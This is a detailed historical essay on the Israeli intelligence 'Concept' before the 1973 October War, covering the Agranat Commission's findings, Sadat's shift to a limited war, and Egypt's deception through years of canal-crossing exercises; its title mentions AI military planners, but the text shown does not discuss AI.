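# The Israeli "Concept" of 1973: how Egypt and Syria exploited a fixed assessment, and what it implies for AI military planners

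## What was the Concept, and why did Israel's defence depend on it?

The Concept (in Hebrew, *konseptzia*) was the working assumption of Israeli military intelligence in the years before the war of October 1973. It held that Egypt would not go to war until it had the air power to strike deep into Israel, and that Syria would not go to war without Egypt. On 6 October 1973, Yom Kippur, the holiest day of the Jewish year, Egypt and Syria attacked together. Egypt still lacked that air power, and Israel had started to call up most of its army only that morning. Israelis call the war the Yom Kippur War, and Arabs call it the October War. Israel recovered and ended the war with the military advantage, but lost more than 2,500 soldiers. A state inquiry, the Agranat Commission (1974), listed "obdurate adherence" to the Concept as the first reason for the surprise.

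The Concept did so much harm because Israel's defence plans relied on a warning of attack, and the intelligence officers who had to give that warning were the same ones who held this wrong assumption.

### The lines of 1967 and the army behind them

In the Six Day War of 5 to 10 June 1967, Israel defeated Egypt, Jordan and Syria and took the Sinai peninsula, the Gaza Strip, the West Bank and the Golan Heights. *The 1973 Arab-Israeli War*, a US Army history by Gawrych published in 1996, puts the gain at 26,476 square miles, a fourfold increase in the country's size. Two of the new lines became the fronts of 1973. In the south-west, Israeli troops held the east bank of the Suez Canal. The canal was 180 to 220 metres wide, and Dayan, the defence minister, once called it "one of the best anti-tank ditches in the world". Behind it Israeli engineers built sand ramparts 20 to 25 metres high and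 a string of small forts, the Bar-Lev Line. In the north-east, Israeli troops held the Golan, a plateau above the towns of the Galilee, where they had far less room to fall back than in the Sinai.

Egypt did not accept the canal as a border. Shelling and raids across it grew into the War of Attrition, which Gawrych dates from 1969 to a ceasefire in August 1970. In January 1970 the Israeli air force bombed Egypt's heartland. President Nasser could not protect his cities, so he turned to the Soviet Union, which sent crews to man Egypt's air defences. He died soon after the ceasefire. When Anwar Sadat succeeded him, the front was quiet and Israel still held Sinai.

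Israel, with just over three million people, could not keep most of its soldiers permanently in uniform as Egypt and Syria did. CIE's *1973 Agranat Commission* (2010), a set of translations from the Center for Israel Education, includes minutes of a meeting on the morning of the war. The chief of staff said there that the army was 25 per cent regulars and 75 per cent reservists, and that he wanted 24 hours to call up all the reserve units. Brookings' *Enigma*, an account by the former CIA analyst Bruce Riedel, gives figures of 80 per cent reservists and at least two days. The times probably differ because Riedel includes the journey to the fronts. By either account, a quarter or less of the army would have to hold the lines for a day or two after any call-up.

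That quarter was heavily outnumbered on 6 October. On the Golan, Brookings counts 177 Israeli tanks against 1,400 Syrian ones. Along the canal, about 450 Israeli soldiers manned 16 forts, with a single armoured division of 290 tanks behind them. They faced five Egyptian infantry divisions with 1,300 tanks and another 400 tanks further back.

A few people made the decisions. Golda Meir was prime minister and left military questions largely to her generals. Moshe Dayan, the defence minister, had been the public face of the 1967 victory. Lieutenant-General David Elazar was chief of staff of the Israel Defense Forces (IDF). Major-General Eli Zeira had been director of Aman, the Military Intelligence Directorate, for about a year when the war began. His head of research, Brigadier-General Aryeh Shalev, had led that work since the autumn of 1967, throughout the Concept's existence. Zvi Zamir ran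 the Mossad, the foreign intelligence service, which recruited agents and collected their reports but had no authority to dispute Aman's estimates.

Sadat chose the kind of war Egypt would fight. His war minister from October 1972 was General Ahmad Ismail Ali, a cautious officer who had earlier, as head of general intelligence, judged the Egyptian forces unready. Saad al-Shazly was chief of the Egyptian general staff. By April 1973, President Hafez al-Assad of Syria had joined Sadat in a firm coalition.

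### Two propositions and what follows from them

In the Agranat Commission's wording, Egypt would not launch a war before it had enough air power to attack Israel in depth, and above all to attack its main airfields, "so as to paralyse the Israel air force". Syria would launch an all-out attack only "simultaneously with Egypt". Put as conditions, they make a short chain:

1. If Egypt has no deep-strike capability, Egypt does not go to war.
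2. If Egypt does not go to war, Syria does not go to war.
3. So if Egypt has no deep-strike capability, neither country goes to war.

The theory reduces the question of a two-front war to whether the Soviet Union has delivered long-range bombers or missiles to Egypt, which an intelligence service can monitor fairly easily. It takes no account of tanks, guns or bridging equipment. Anyone who accepts both propositions, and knows that the bombers have not come, has to explain five Syrian divisions on the edge of the Golan as something other than preparation for war. Because the estimate for Syria depends on the estimate for Egypt, one mistake about Egypt is enough to produce a surprise on both fronts.

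The second proposition was correct, since Syria attacked at the same time as Egypt. According to the Mossad's last report before the war, translated in Israel State Archives' *The fateful telegram to Yisrael Lior*, Assad was going along with the Egyptians because this was his only chance to recover the Golan, while Sadat's plans did not depend on Syria. Only the first proposition was wrong, but the Concept's conclusion depended on it.

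People also used the term more loosely. Brookings' *The fog of certainty* defines it as the belief that the Arab states would not start a war they could not win. *The Roots of the “Preconception” before the Yom Kippur War*, from Israel's Institute for National Security Studies (INSS), examines a speech of 17 July 1973 in which Dayan presented a still looser version to senior members of the security establishment. He talked about American support for Israel, the weakness of the Arab world, and détente between Washington and Moscow, which gave both powers a reason to keep the region quiet. He said little about the military balance. The difference between the versions matters because an analyst can look for a definite event that would refute the strict one, but not the loose one, which also leaves open what a government in Cairo might count as winning. From here on, "the Concept" means the strict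 version, which the Commission wrote down.

### Where the Concept came from

Israeli analysts based the Concept largely on information from Egypt. Their main source was Ashraf Marwan, Nasser's son-in-law and later a confidant of Sadat, who offered his services to the Mossad in London around 1969 or 1970. According to Brookings, the Mossad paid him 50,000 pounds a meeting, and in return he brought the Egyptian order of battle, the plans for crossing the canal, and minutes of Nasser's talks in the Kremlin. Historians still argue about his loyalty, though most who have studied the evidence think he was a genuine agent.

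Marwan reported that Sadat would not attack without other Arab states beside him and a way to counter the Israeli air force. That would have to include longer-range fighter-bombers, to hit Israeli aircraft at their bases, and Scud surface-to-surface missiles, to threaten Tel Aviv so that Israel would hesitate to bomb Cairo. These demands were understandable after the raids of January 1970. Both weapons had to come from the Soviet Union.

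Gawrych's account of a January 1972 meeting at Sadat's residence in Giza supports the substance of what Marwan said. Most of the senior commanders there resisted going to war in the near future, and General Muhammad Sadiq, then war minister, made the strongest case. The army's own studies put casualties from crossing the canal at 17,000, and Soviet calculations went as high as 35,000 in the first four days. Sadiq argued that Egypt would gain nothing from so bloody a fight for a strip of sand. He wanted to wait until Egypt had a much better-trained and better-equipped force of 250,000 men that could defeat Israel decisively, and an air force that could challenge Israel's. Apparently only Shazly and the commander of the artillery were willing to risk a smaller operation.

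In early 1972 the Concept was close to a fair summary of what the Egyptian high command thought. But it summarised a policy, which Sadat could change on his own. He replaced Sadiq with Ahmad Ismail in October 1972, and by the time war came the Concept had, in the Commission's view, become obsolete in practice.

### Why it was reasonable to believe

The air balance alone was strong evidence for the Concept. In 1967 Israeli pilots had destroyed 304 Egyptian aircraft on the ground, and the Egyptian army in Sinai had then collapsed without air cover. By the summer of 1972 Israel had 432 combat aircraft, including 140 American F-4 Phantoms. Egypt had more, about 550 in Gawrych's list, but they were older Soviet types with poorer electronics and missiles. Israeli pilots flew about 200 hours a year and Egyptian pilots about 70. Moscow refused to supply the more advanced MiG-23 and the Tu-22 bomber.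 Egyptian officers knew that the air force was the weak part of their armed forces. Attacking across open desert in those conditions looked suicidal, and Israeli officers thought Egypt was still a couple of years from having the means to strike deep into Israel.

Aman had also used the Concept to make a correct forecast in the spring of 1973, against a warning from Marwan, Israel's best agent. At the end of 1972 Aman had put the probability of an Egyptian attempt to cross the canal in the coming year at "close to zero". In April 1973 Marwan sent the Mossad a code word for imminent war and then named the middle of May. Zeira told the government on 24 April that Egypt understood its own inferiority and was very unlikely to open fire in May. The IDF still took precautions. It went on an alert code-named Blue-White, which lasted until August, called up a limited number of reservists and moved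 some units forward. The attack Marwan had warned of did not come.

Aman's success in May was weak evidence for the Concept, because the lack of an attack that month was consistent with almost any theory in which Egypt was waiting for something, including one in which it was waiting for October. The government gave the success much more weight. When Shalev briefed Meir on 3 October 1973, three days before the attack, he reminded her that Aman had been right in May.

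### The warning undertaking

Israel left itself unready for war because the director of Aman had promised the IDF that he could give notice of any enemy intention to launch all-out war, early enough for an orderly call-up of the reserves. The belief that war was improbable did not by itself commit Israel to being unready. The Agranat Commission found that the director's promise had become the firm foundation of the IDF's defence plans, and that there were "no grounds" for making it so absolute.

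Accounts differ on how much warning Israel could expect. Gawrych writes that Zeira promised 48 hours. Brookings treats two days as the minimum the army needed, and says that Aman had stated in writing in 1972 that five or six days was much more likely. Zeira actually gave notice at about 04:30 on the day of the attack, less than ten hours before the first shells.

The generals had good reason to want such a promise. Calling up the reserves takes a small country's men away from their jobs and can look like preparation for an attack. Even on the morning of 6 October, Dayan argued for a partial call-up of some 50,000 to 60,000 men, saying that anything larger would make Israel seem to be starting the war. An army in that position would like to mobilise as late as it safely can, and the promise set that limit.

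The weak point was the word "intention". Photographs could show tanks, but judging what they were for required a view of what Sadat meant to do, and Aman's view was the Concept. Israel therefore had two safeguards on paper, a judgement that war was unlikely and a warning in case that judgement was wrong. Both depended on Aman's belief in the Concept, so if the Concept was wrong, the warning would probably fail too.

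No one was in a position to notice this, because Aman was the only body in the country that evaluated intelligence. The chief of staff, the defence minister, the prime minister and the cabinet all received only its estimate. The Mossad could pass on what Marwan told it but could not issue a competing assessment.

### What the plans left out

Israel had two plans for Sinai. The first, Dovecoat, was meant to stop a limited crossing at or near the water using only regular forces. These were a reinforced armoured division with a little over 300 tanks, 70 guns and 18,000 troops. About 800 infantrymen would man the forts. One brigade of 110 tanks would wait a few miles behind them and race to the ramparts, with two more brigades in reserve to strengthen the line and counter-attack. If the regulars proved too few, the general staff would activate the second plan, Rock, which added two reserve armoured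 divisions. Gawrych notes that all this planning assumed nearly 48 hours of warning, during which the air force would attack the Arab missile batteries while the reserves travelled to the front.

A plan for regular forces did exist, but the Commission could not find one "properly worked out in detail" for regular forces alone to stop an all-out surprise attack on the Egyptian and Syrian fronts at once. It attributed the gap to total reliance on Aman's assurance that it would give warning. A guaranteed warning would have made such a plan unnecessary.

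Israeli planners relied on other optimistic estimates to cover the gap in their defences. They reckoned that Egyptian engineers would need at least 24 hours, and perhaps 48, to get through the sand ramparts and establish a bridgehead of any size. The Egyptians had found that high-pressure water pumps could open a passage in about two hours. The planners expected the air force to cover any remaining gap. The Algemeiner's *The Yom Kippur War* (2020) quotes the air force commander, Hod, telling Elazar on 19 April 1973 that his aircraft would cover "like an umbrella" for the shortage of tanks in Sinai and could hold off any beachhead for 24 hours.

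That promise looks doubtful given Elazar's own estimates on 6 October. He told Meir that the air force could destroy the Syrian air force by noon, but would then need another 30 hours for the Syrian missile batteries. During that time it would not be free to provide cover over the canal. The minutes do not show anyone in the room connecting the two figures. Elazar said that morning that if the attack came in ten hours, the regular forces would be fully deployed to meet it.

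Elazar's confidence in the regular army seems to have been a separate mistake, for which Aman was only partly responsible. Shmuel Even's INSS study, *Forty-Five Years Since the Yom Kippur War*, credits Elazar with putting the regular army on high alert and reinforcing the lines on 5 October, despite Zeira's assessment that war was extremely unlikely. But it also finds that Elazar and Dayan misjudged the risk that those forces would struggle to hold until the reserves arrived. A better estimate from Aman would have brought the reserves sooner, but it would not have corrected the two men's beliefs about how well the regular army could hold on the first day.

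### What the Agranat Commission found

The government set up the Commission in November 1973 under Shimon Agranat, president of the Supreme Court. The other members were a second Supreme Court justice, the state comptroller and two former chiefs of staff. Their interim report of 1 April 1974 gives three reasons why those responsible for the estimate failed. The first was their rigid adherence to the Concept, and the second was the warning undertaking. The third was that Aman's research branch explained away numerous warning reports in the days just before the war, treating the Syrian deployment as defensive and the Egyptian one as an exercise like earlier ones. The Concept (*konseptzia*) as an explanation for the surprise dates from this report. Jerusalem Strategic Tribune's *Was Groupthink Responsible for Israel’s Surprise in the 1973 War* traces it to the Commission's five members, and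 some historians have since disputed that explanation.

The Agranat Commission judged individual soldiers much more harshly than ministers. It described Zeira as an officer of outstanding intellect who had inherited the Concept, adopted it and helped to strengthen it, and who was too ready to act as final arbiter on intelligence in Israel. It concluded that he could not remain director. Shalev had testified that he kept an open mind about the Concept and was prepared to re-examine it from time to time. The Commission compared this testimony with his department's papers, found that his estimates had never departed from the Concept, and concluded that he could not stay in intelligence either.

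The Commission held Elazar personally responsible for both the assessment and the army's readiness, and recommended that his appointment end. Its reasoning did not depend on the Concept. It found that he should have proposed a partial mobilisation at the start of the week, to keep Israeli strength in proportion to the forces opposite, and a large one by the morning of Friday 5 October at the latest, "even assuming that the enemy's intentions were still not clear". By that standard, a commander should respond to what the enemy can do without waiting to establish what it intends.

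The Commission found that Dayan, by contrast, had acted reasonably, because he had no duty to order precautions beyond those his advisers recommended. It praised Meir for deciding on full mobilisation on the Saturday morning. Much of the public found this division of blame hard to accept. The IDF and Defense Establishment Archive's *The "Agranat Commission" Report* records that Meir's government resigned that April.

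Israel also had the wrong hour for the attack. Zamir met Marwan in London on the night of 5 October, and his report moved the accepted estimate from "low probability" to near certainty, according to the Israel State Archives' *The Yom Kippur War October 1973*. His telegram, as the Archives translate it, gives the time of attack as "towards evening". Zeira's notice to the IDF gave 18:00. According to Brookings, Marwan took that hour from an Egyptian war plan he knew. Egypt and Syria had by then agreed on 14:00, a compromise between the Syrians, who wanted an earlier start, and the Egyptians, who wanted one nearer dusk. The attack therefore came four hours earlier than the IDF had been told, which shortened a mobilisation that was already too short and caught the regular tanks on the canal front out of position.

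### Timeline, 1967 to 6 October 1973

- 5–10 June 1967: Israel takes Sinai, Gaza, the West Bank and the Golan Heights.
- 1969 to August 1970: War of Attrition along the Suez Canal. Around this time Marwan approaches the Mossad in London.
- Autumn 1970: Nasser dies and Sadat succeeds him.
- January 1972: most senior Egyptian commanders advise Sadat against an early war.
- July 1972: Sadat expels his Soviet military advisers.
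- October 1972: Sadat dismisses Sadiq and appoints Ahmad Ismail war minister.
- April to August 1973: Israel keeps up the Blue-White alert after Marwan warns of war in May. No attack follows.
- 21 August 1973: Syrian and Egyptian officers begin secret talks in Alexandria on the plan of attack.
- 25 September 1973: King Hussein of Jordan, at a secret meeting near Tel Aviv, warns Meir of war.
- 1 October 1973: Egypt begins the exercise TAHRIR 41 along the canal, with 7 October as its announced end.
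- 5 October 1973: Elazar puts the regular army on high alert. Late that evening Marwan tells Zamir in London that war will start the next day.
- 6 October 1973, 03:50: a telephone call brings Zamir's warning to Meir. At about 04:30 Zeira tells the IDF to expect the attack at 18:00.
- 6 October 1973, about 09:00: Meir sides with Elazar against Dayan and approves a large call-up of reserves.
- 6 October 1973, about 14:00: Egypt and Syria attack, four hours before Israel expects them.

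## How did the Concept go out of date?

When Israeli analysts formed the Concept, most of Egypt's generals did want to wait for better weapons. Sadat stopped waiting in October 1972. He chose a smaller war that Egypt could fight with the weapons it had, while Aman kept watching for long-range bombers that he no longer needed.

### The decision of October 1972

Sadat had been thinking about a small war since early in his presidency. On 3 June 1971, Gawrych records, he told his commanders to plan within Egypt's capabilities, "nothing more", and said that holding even ten centimetres of Sinai would change the political situation completely. Muhammad Heikal, a confidant of Nasser, had already argued in the newspaper *al-Ahram* in 1969 that Egypt could gain a great deal from winning a single battle, even if the Israeli army fell back only a few kilometres. He argued that Israelis would stop believing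 their army was invincible and that the United States would change its policy. He pictured Egypt destroying two or three Israeli divisions, far more than it managed in 1973.

Most of Egypt's senior commanders opposed going to war soon, and told Sadat so at Giza in January 1972. The army wanted another five to ten years, but Sadat overruled them for political reasons because he did not think the government could wait that long. Egyptians were angry at a state of "no war, no peace", and the economy could not support an army on a war footing for much longer. An analyst who applied the Concept would consider what Egypt needed in order to fight but would overlook these pressures to go to war.

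The break came on 24 October 1972, at a stormy session of the Supreme Council of the Armed Forces. Sadat dismissed Sadiq, the war minister, along with the deputy minister and the commanders of the navy and the Cairo district. Sadiq's replacement, Ahmad Ismail, was loyal, and his caution suited a plan that required capturing little territory.

Abouseada (2000), an Egyptian brigadier general, dates the final decision to November in *The Crossing of the Suez Canal, October 6, 1973*. He describes a choice between returning to attrition and fighting a limited war. The high command rejected attrition because it had already failed once and would bring heavier Israeli retaliation. The two dates are compatible, since Sadat removed the leading opponents of a limited war in October and the command settled on one in November.

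Zeira became head of Aman that same October, according to *How onetime rising star Eli Zeira's successive miscalculations cost his country* (2025). He inherited the Concept in the month it stopped matching Egyptian policy.

### What Sadat wanted from a war

Sadiq had argued that a strip of sand was not worth the casualties, but Sadat wanted it mainly for the effect its loss would have on Israelis. Egyptian planners believed that Israel refused to negotiate because of a set of beliefs they called the "Israeli Security Theory". *The Illusion of Defeat* (Meek, 2016) lists five of these beliefs, including that Arab armies could not recover land by force, that Israel could mobilise quickly and deal with its enemies one at a time, and that it had to carry any war onto Arab territory at once, finish within a week and avoid heavy casualties. Egypt could discredit most of them by crossing the canal,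 staying there and killing many Israeli soldiers, even if the Israeli army remained stronger.

Sadat's written orders fit this aim. On 1 October 1973 he told Ahmad Ismail to inflict the heaviest possible losses and convince Israel that the occupation was not worth continuing. Ismail then asked for a second directive, apparently to put on record that the war had limited objectives. Sadat issued it on 5 October, ordering him to end the ceasefire, inflict the greatest possible losses and liberate land in stages as the army's means allowed. Neither directive made defeating the Israeli army a goal.

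Sadat also meant the war to influence Washington. He thought that only American pressure would get Sinai back, and in 1972 the United States had no reason to apply any. Henry Kissinger, the national security adviser, believed that a long stalemate would make the Arabs more moderate. Kipnis (2023) describes how Sadat opened a secret channel to Kissinger in February 1973 while preparing his army for a limited war in case his peace initiative failed. His condition for going to war was now largely diplomatic. Israel could observe that condition better than it could any shipment of aircraft, because its own government was deciding what to offer. According to Jerusalem Strategic Tribune, on 1 March Meir would concede no more to Nixon and Kissinger than a pullback a few dozen kilometres east of the canal, while Sadat wanted a guarantee of eventual full withdrawal.

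Sadat explained some of this publicly in an April 1973 interview with *Newsweek*, where he compared American analysts' view of Egypt with their view of Vietnam: "You simply forgot to feed Vietnamese psychology into the computer." His aides told the interviewer that the Vietnamese Communists had lost militarily in 1968 and 1972 but still won a psychological victory.

It was reasonable to doubt that such a war could work. Sadiq, who knew the Egyptian army far better than any Israeli did, doubted it too. Kissinger recalled an American assessment from the end of 1972 that even a limited attack would have no rational purpose. Meek notes that the State Department's intelligence bureau reported during 1973 that Egypt might resume fighting, but that the CIA and the Pentagon's intelligence agency overrode it.

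### Fighting without control of the air

Egypt's air force was still no match for Israel's, so Egyptian planners kept the battle inside the area their surface-to-air missiles could protect.

Around the time of the 1970 ceasefire, Egypt had moved Soviet-made SAM-2 and SAM-3 anti-aircraft missiles close to the canal, where they covered about 20 kilometres of Sinai. The planners limited the bridgeheads to a depth of 12 to 15 kilometres, so that Israeli pilots would have to fly into the missiles' range to attack them. Troops could also take lighter weapons to the east bank, including the vehicle-mounted SAM-6 and the SAM-7, which one soldier could carry. Egyptian aircraft did not have to defeat the Israeli air force. They would bomb targets in Sinai at the start and then withdraw to guard the country west of the canal.

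The army could not advance far because it depended on anti-aircraft missiles for cover. A SAM-2 or SAM-3 battery needed at least nine hours to move, and the mountain passes that control the road into Sinai were 50 to 55 kilometres from the canal, more than 30 kilometres beyond the missiles' cover.

Israeli tanks were the next danger. In the worst case, Egyptian planners expected companies and battalions to counter-attack within 15 to 30 minutes and a full brigade within two hours. Egypt's engineers needed about two hours to open the ramparts for its own tanks, so until then the infantry would have to stop the Israeli tanks alone. It carried the Sagger, a guided missile with a range of about a mile, and the RPG-7, a rocket launcher effective at up to 325 yards. These weapons were especially dangerous to Israel's armoured brigades because, after 1967, the Israeli army had put its money into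 tanks and neglected the infantry and artillery that could have suppressed the men firing them. It relied on aircraft instead of artillery, and Egypt's anti-aircraft missiles made air support much harder.

The Algemeiner argues that even two or three more days' warning would not have changed the first days on the Egyptian front, because Israeli methods did not suit this kind of war. Israel's first counter-offensive in Sinai had failed by the third day of the war, which gives the argument some support, but reserves already in position might still have done better.

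Egypt also attacked along the whole canal, a front of about 175 kilometres. Five infantry divisions, each with an armoured brigade added, crossed with no main effort, so that Israeli commanders would lose hours looking for one. The wide front was also meant to force Israel to spread out its air strikes. Syria's simultaneous attack on the Golan reduced Israel's usual advantage of moving forces between fronts along short internal roads. Elazar expected the air force to spend 30 hours on Syrian missile batteries, so the second front was very useful to Egypt.

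On 14 October, with the bridgeheads secure, Sadat ordered an advance towards the passes for political reasons. Meek calls the advance a disaster because the army left its missile cover, lost the initiative, and faced a successful Israeli counter-attack two days later. Aman had been right about what would happen to an Egyptian army that pushed into Sinai without air power, but wrong to think that Egypt had to do so to gain anything from a war.

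### The expulsion of the Soviet advisers

In July 1972, three months before he dismissed Sadiq, Sadat expelled the Soviet military advisers, some 15,000 to 20,000 people by Meek's count. This made war look more distant to anyone who accepted the Concept, because they believed Egypt was waiting for bombers and missiles that only the Soviet Union could supply, and Sadat had just insulted the Soviets. The United States and Israel concluded that he had no military option left. Kipnis recounts that Yitzhak Rabin, then Israel's ambassador in Washington, reported soon afterwards that the American policy of frustrating Egypt's hopes of Soviet rescue had succeeded. Egyptian press stories about problems with Soviet equipment later reinforced the impression that Egypt was weak.

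Expelling the Soviet advisers made it easier for Sadat to go to war. His army could now prepare without interference, and the Kremlin was less likely to learn of an attack in time to prevent it. The expulsion also pleased Egyptian officers, who had long resented what they saw as Soviet arrogance. Sadat had hoped for an American offer in return, and when none came he had one more reason to think that diplomacy alone would fail.

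The damage to Egypt's supplies did not last. Gawrych writes that Soviet military aid resumed at the beginning of 1973, in greater quantities than before. *We Will be Two Ismails*, a history of Soviet-Egyptian dealings that year, describes Ahmad Ismail shuttling between Moscow and Damascus to arrange weapons and war plans while Hafez Ismail, Sadat's national security adviser, impressed Kissinger with peace proposals in Washington.

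In the summer of 1972, an analyst could have explained the expulsion of Soviet advisers in two ways. Sadat might have given up on war, or he might have decided to fight without waiting for Soviet bombers. Either decision would have made him more willing to quarrel with his supplier, so the expulsion alone could not show which he had made. The new Soviet deliveries in 1973 were a reason to reconsider, since Egypt was no longer short of Soviet help and its new war minister was busy preparing for war.

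### Did the Scuds meet the condition?

The Soviet weapons that reached Egypt in 1973 included the Scud surface-to-surface missile, which some versions of the Concept mentioned. Accounts disagree about when it arrived. Gawrych writes that a small number came in mid-September, while Jerusalem Strategic Tribune puts Scuds in Egypt from early summer. Bergman reports in *The Nuclear Secrets of the Yom Kippur War* that American spy planes and satellites confirmed several that year in the Nile Delta, from where they could strike deep into Israel.

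According to Jerusalem Strategic Tribune, Israeli intelligence analysts debated whether the missiles had been shipped, whether the Soviet instructors who came with them controlled them, and what rules would govern their use once operational. They concluded that the Egyptian army probably could not use them yet. In the Tribune's view, they were wrong. During the war, Sadat publicly cited the missiles to warn Israel against striking Egyptian cities.

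Whether the Scuds satisfied the Concept depends on the wording. The Agranat Commission's version required air power that a handful of missiles could hardly provide. The Wilson Quarterly (2014) gives the condition much as Marwan had reported it, as long-range aircraft together with Scuds, and Egypt had met half of that. In the Jerusalem Strategic Tribune's version, Sadat needed a weapon that could reach Israeli cities, so that both sides would spare each other's home fronts and keep the fighting in Sinai. Usable Scuds would have met this condition in full. Aman would then have made a factual mistake about the missiles, which it could have corrected without giving up its theory.

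The order of events is evidence against that reading. Sadat settled on a limited war in the autumn of 1972, and on every account the Scuds came months later. His limited plan did not require control of the air over Sinai. The missile batteries on the canal could not remove the danger that Israel would bomb Egypt's interior again, as it had in January 1970, but the Scuds probably helped reduce it. Egypt's air defences were much stronger by 1973, and with the Scuds Sadat could also threaten to hit back, which gave Cairo some protection. He appears to have accepted whatever risk remained.

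### A stand-in for intent

Aman could not see what Sadat intended, so it tracked Egypt's forces, which it could count, and treated his aim as fixed. This was sensible while Egypt aimed to retake Sinai in a major war, because it could not attempt that without a much stronger air force. But a country needs only enough force to achieve its aim. Once Sadat lowered his aim, the forces he already had were sufficient, although the number of bombers had not changed.

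Better spying on Egyptian airfields would have confirmed that the bombers had not arrived, and probably made Aman more confident in its mistake. The Concept did not cover the signs that mattered, such as anti-tank missiles and the pumps for breaching the sand ramparts. Egyptian engineers used the pumps in training exercises, but Gawrych writes that the Israelis apparently failed to appreciate the pumps' significance. Someone who believed that Egypt would not cross the canal before about 1975 would not have thought it urgent to find out how fast it could cross.

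In Aman's defence, counting aircraft at least gave it accurate information about Egypt, and its more direct attempt to judge Sadat was no more successful at predicting war. Israeli intelligence drew up a personality assessment that, in Meek's summary, described him as colourless, weak and narrow-minded, and analysts concluded from it that he would not go to war.

### Which reports of the change reached Israel?

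Sadat made his threats publicly and also sent messages through visitors who travelled from Cairo to Jerusalem. The secret reports were more specific. According to Mosaic's *Could an Egyptian Spy's Warning Have Averted the Yom Kippur War?* (2016), Marwan repeatedly told the Israelis throughout 1972 and 1973 that Sadat was "absolutely determined to go to war". If he was right, the Concept's first proposition was false, or soon would be.

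Marwan's warnings were weaker evidence than his earlier material. A former Aman researcher, writing for the Israeli site ICGS, recalls that between June 1972 and July 1973 Marwan named one date after another for an attack and added his own opinions without supporting documents. In 1971 he had backed up his account of what Egypt was waiting for with minutes of meetings in Sadat's office and of summits with Soviet leaders. Analysts now had only his word that the policy had changed, and that word became less credible each time a date passed without an attack. Middle East Eye's *Israel* reports that many in the Israeli establishment ignored him, and that a main reason was that they considered him unreliable.

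It is less clear whether Israel ever learned of the limited plan. ICGS says Marwan passed on a 1971 plan for an advance to the passes but never reported that the army had narrowed it in 1972. It cites Colonel Yaakov Rosenfeld, head of the military desk in Aman's Egypt branch, who said the branch did not know of the new version. It also acknowledges that other accounts contradict him. Zamir later claimed to have provided information about the new strategy, but Zeira denied it.

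The ICGS writer believes that Marwan must have known of the change and withheld it because he was working for Egypt. *A Question of Loyalty* (2015) examines the arguments that he was a double agent and finds them groundless. If Marwan did not report the change, that is weak evidence of treachery, since a spy can fail to obtain a plan or fail to see why it matters.

Even the complete plan might not have persuaded Aman. The Egyptian plan, Operation Badr, had a second phase in which the army would advance to the passes, and senior officers planned and trained as if they would carry it out. Only a very small circle, including Sadat, Ismail and Shazly, had no real commitment to that phase. An Israeli analyst reading the plan would have found an advance beyond the missile cover, an operation Egypt could not survive without air power, and could have taken it as further proof that Egypt was not ready.

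The change of war minister and Sadat's impatience were both public, and these alone could have led Aman to ask whether Marwan's documents still described Egyptian policy. The Jerusalem Strategic Tribune argues that the documents were genuine and that the Concept drawn from them was sound when it was new but needed constant updating. In autumn 1973, Aman was still checking Soviet deliveries against conditions that Egyptian leaders had set about two years earlier.

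## How did Egypt and Syria teach Israel to expect exercises?

In the autumn of 1973 Egypt had to move bridges, boats and assault troops to the Suez Canal in view of Israeli soldiers on the opposite bank. It could not hide so large a movement, so it disguised its preparations for the attack of 6 October as an exercise. Israel was used to such exercises because the Egyptian army had practised crossing the canal every year since 1968. Over the same months, Egyptian officials encouraged the Israeli belief that Egypt was too weak to fight and could not work with Syria.

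The deception plan, which some historians call Operation Spark, used three methods that accounts of the war often treat as one. Egypt concealed facts, above all the date of the attack. It planted false reports, such as stories that Sadat was ill and looking for a house in Europe. It also conditioned Israeli observers by openly repeating real actions until they no longer looked like signs of danger. An intelligence service can defeat concealment with a well-placed spy and a false report with a second source. Conditioning is harder to defeat by checking facts, because the facts are true.

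### What Egypt learned from Israeli interviews

Egypt knew little about Israel in 1967. *Egipskie przygotowania do forsowania Kanału Sueskiego podczas wojny Jom Kippur* (Przybyło, 2022), a Polish study of Egypt's preparations to cross the Suez Canal, describes an intelligence service that spent its effort on political intrigue and on watching Egyptian officers for signs of a coup. After the defeat, the generals asked why they had lost and what Israel's strategy depended on.

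Israel had never published a formal statement of its security doctrine, so Sadat ordered his staff to work it out from what Israeli leaders said in public. The fullest open account of this is Tal Tovy's chapter in a US Army collection, Rein's *Weaving the Tangled Web* (2018). The analysts relied on press interviews. Israelis then learned about defence almost entirely from newspapers and broadcasters, which were close to the political and military leadership, so an interview with a minister or a general was good evidence of what the government thought. The election due in October 1973 produced more of these statements than usual, including predictions about how likely a war with Egypt was.

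According to Przybyło, the weaknesses the Egyptians found in Israel included its dependence on reserves and the great expense of each call-up. That expense gives a government good reason to hesitate when a warning is as ambiguous as an exercise near the border.

Meir, Dayan and Elazar said in interviews that Egypt was weaker without its Soviet advisers. Israeli leaders also doubted that Arab states could coordinate a war. The Egyptians took these remarks as an accurate guide to Israeli thinking and chose false reports that matched it. Rein, the collection's editor, calls the idea behind this the Magruder Principle: it is easier to strengthen a belief an opponent already holds than to persuade him of a new one.

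Israeli newspapers also showed the Egyptians whether the plan was working, and did so sooner than most deceivers find out. The papers regularly reported what Egyptian leaders said, and senior Israelis concluded that Egypt was not going to war. In the spring of 1973, however, Israel responded to reports of war with the Blue-White alert, and the Egyptians then had to reassure Israel again.

Cairo still could not learn from the press what Aman's analysts wrote in secret or what agents were telling the Mossad. A government may also sound more confident in public than it is. Egypt was fortunate that in 1973 Aman's secret estimate was much the same as the one Israeli leaders gave in interviews.

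The Egyptians also had to decide whom to influence. Edmondson, a US Army major, argues in *Deception Through Perception* (2020) that they aimed at Golda Meir, because only the prime minister could order the reserves to mobilise. He infers that power from the conduct of earlier prime ministers, since no Israeli law of the time specified who held it. He cites no Egyptian document that names her. Meir could learn of most of the military measures only through the lookouts, radio interceptors and analysts who reported on Egypt, so Aman was at least the immediate audience.

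### Five years of real exercises

The exercises began as training. From autumn 1968 the Egyptian general headquarters ran a strategic exercise of about a week each year to practise commanding all the services in conditions close to war. The army named the series TAHRIR, Arabic for "liberation". Tovy describes exercises every spring and autumn, while Edmondson counts at least one a year. Przybyło calls them staff exercises, which the war minister usually led and the president sometimes attended. The scenario stayed much the same, with Egyptian forces crossing the canal, setting up a bridgehead and pushing on into Sinai.

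According to Shazly, each exercise was more elaborate than the one before. An Israeli analyst who had followed the series would therefore have expected the 1973 exercise to be the largest so far, and could not have known from its size alone that it was different.

Egypt also kept five infantry divisions in defensive positions on the canal all year, the same divisions that would cross it on 6 October. Because they were already there, Egypt did not have to move its main assault force forward at the last minute, and Israeli observers had long ago grown used to its presence.

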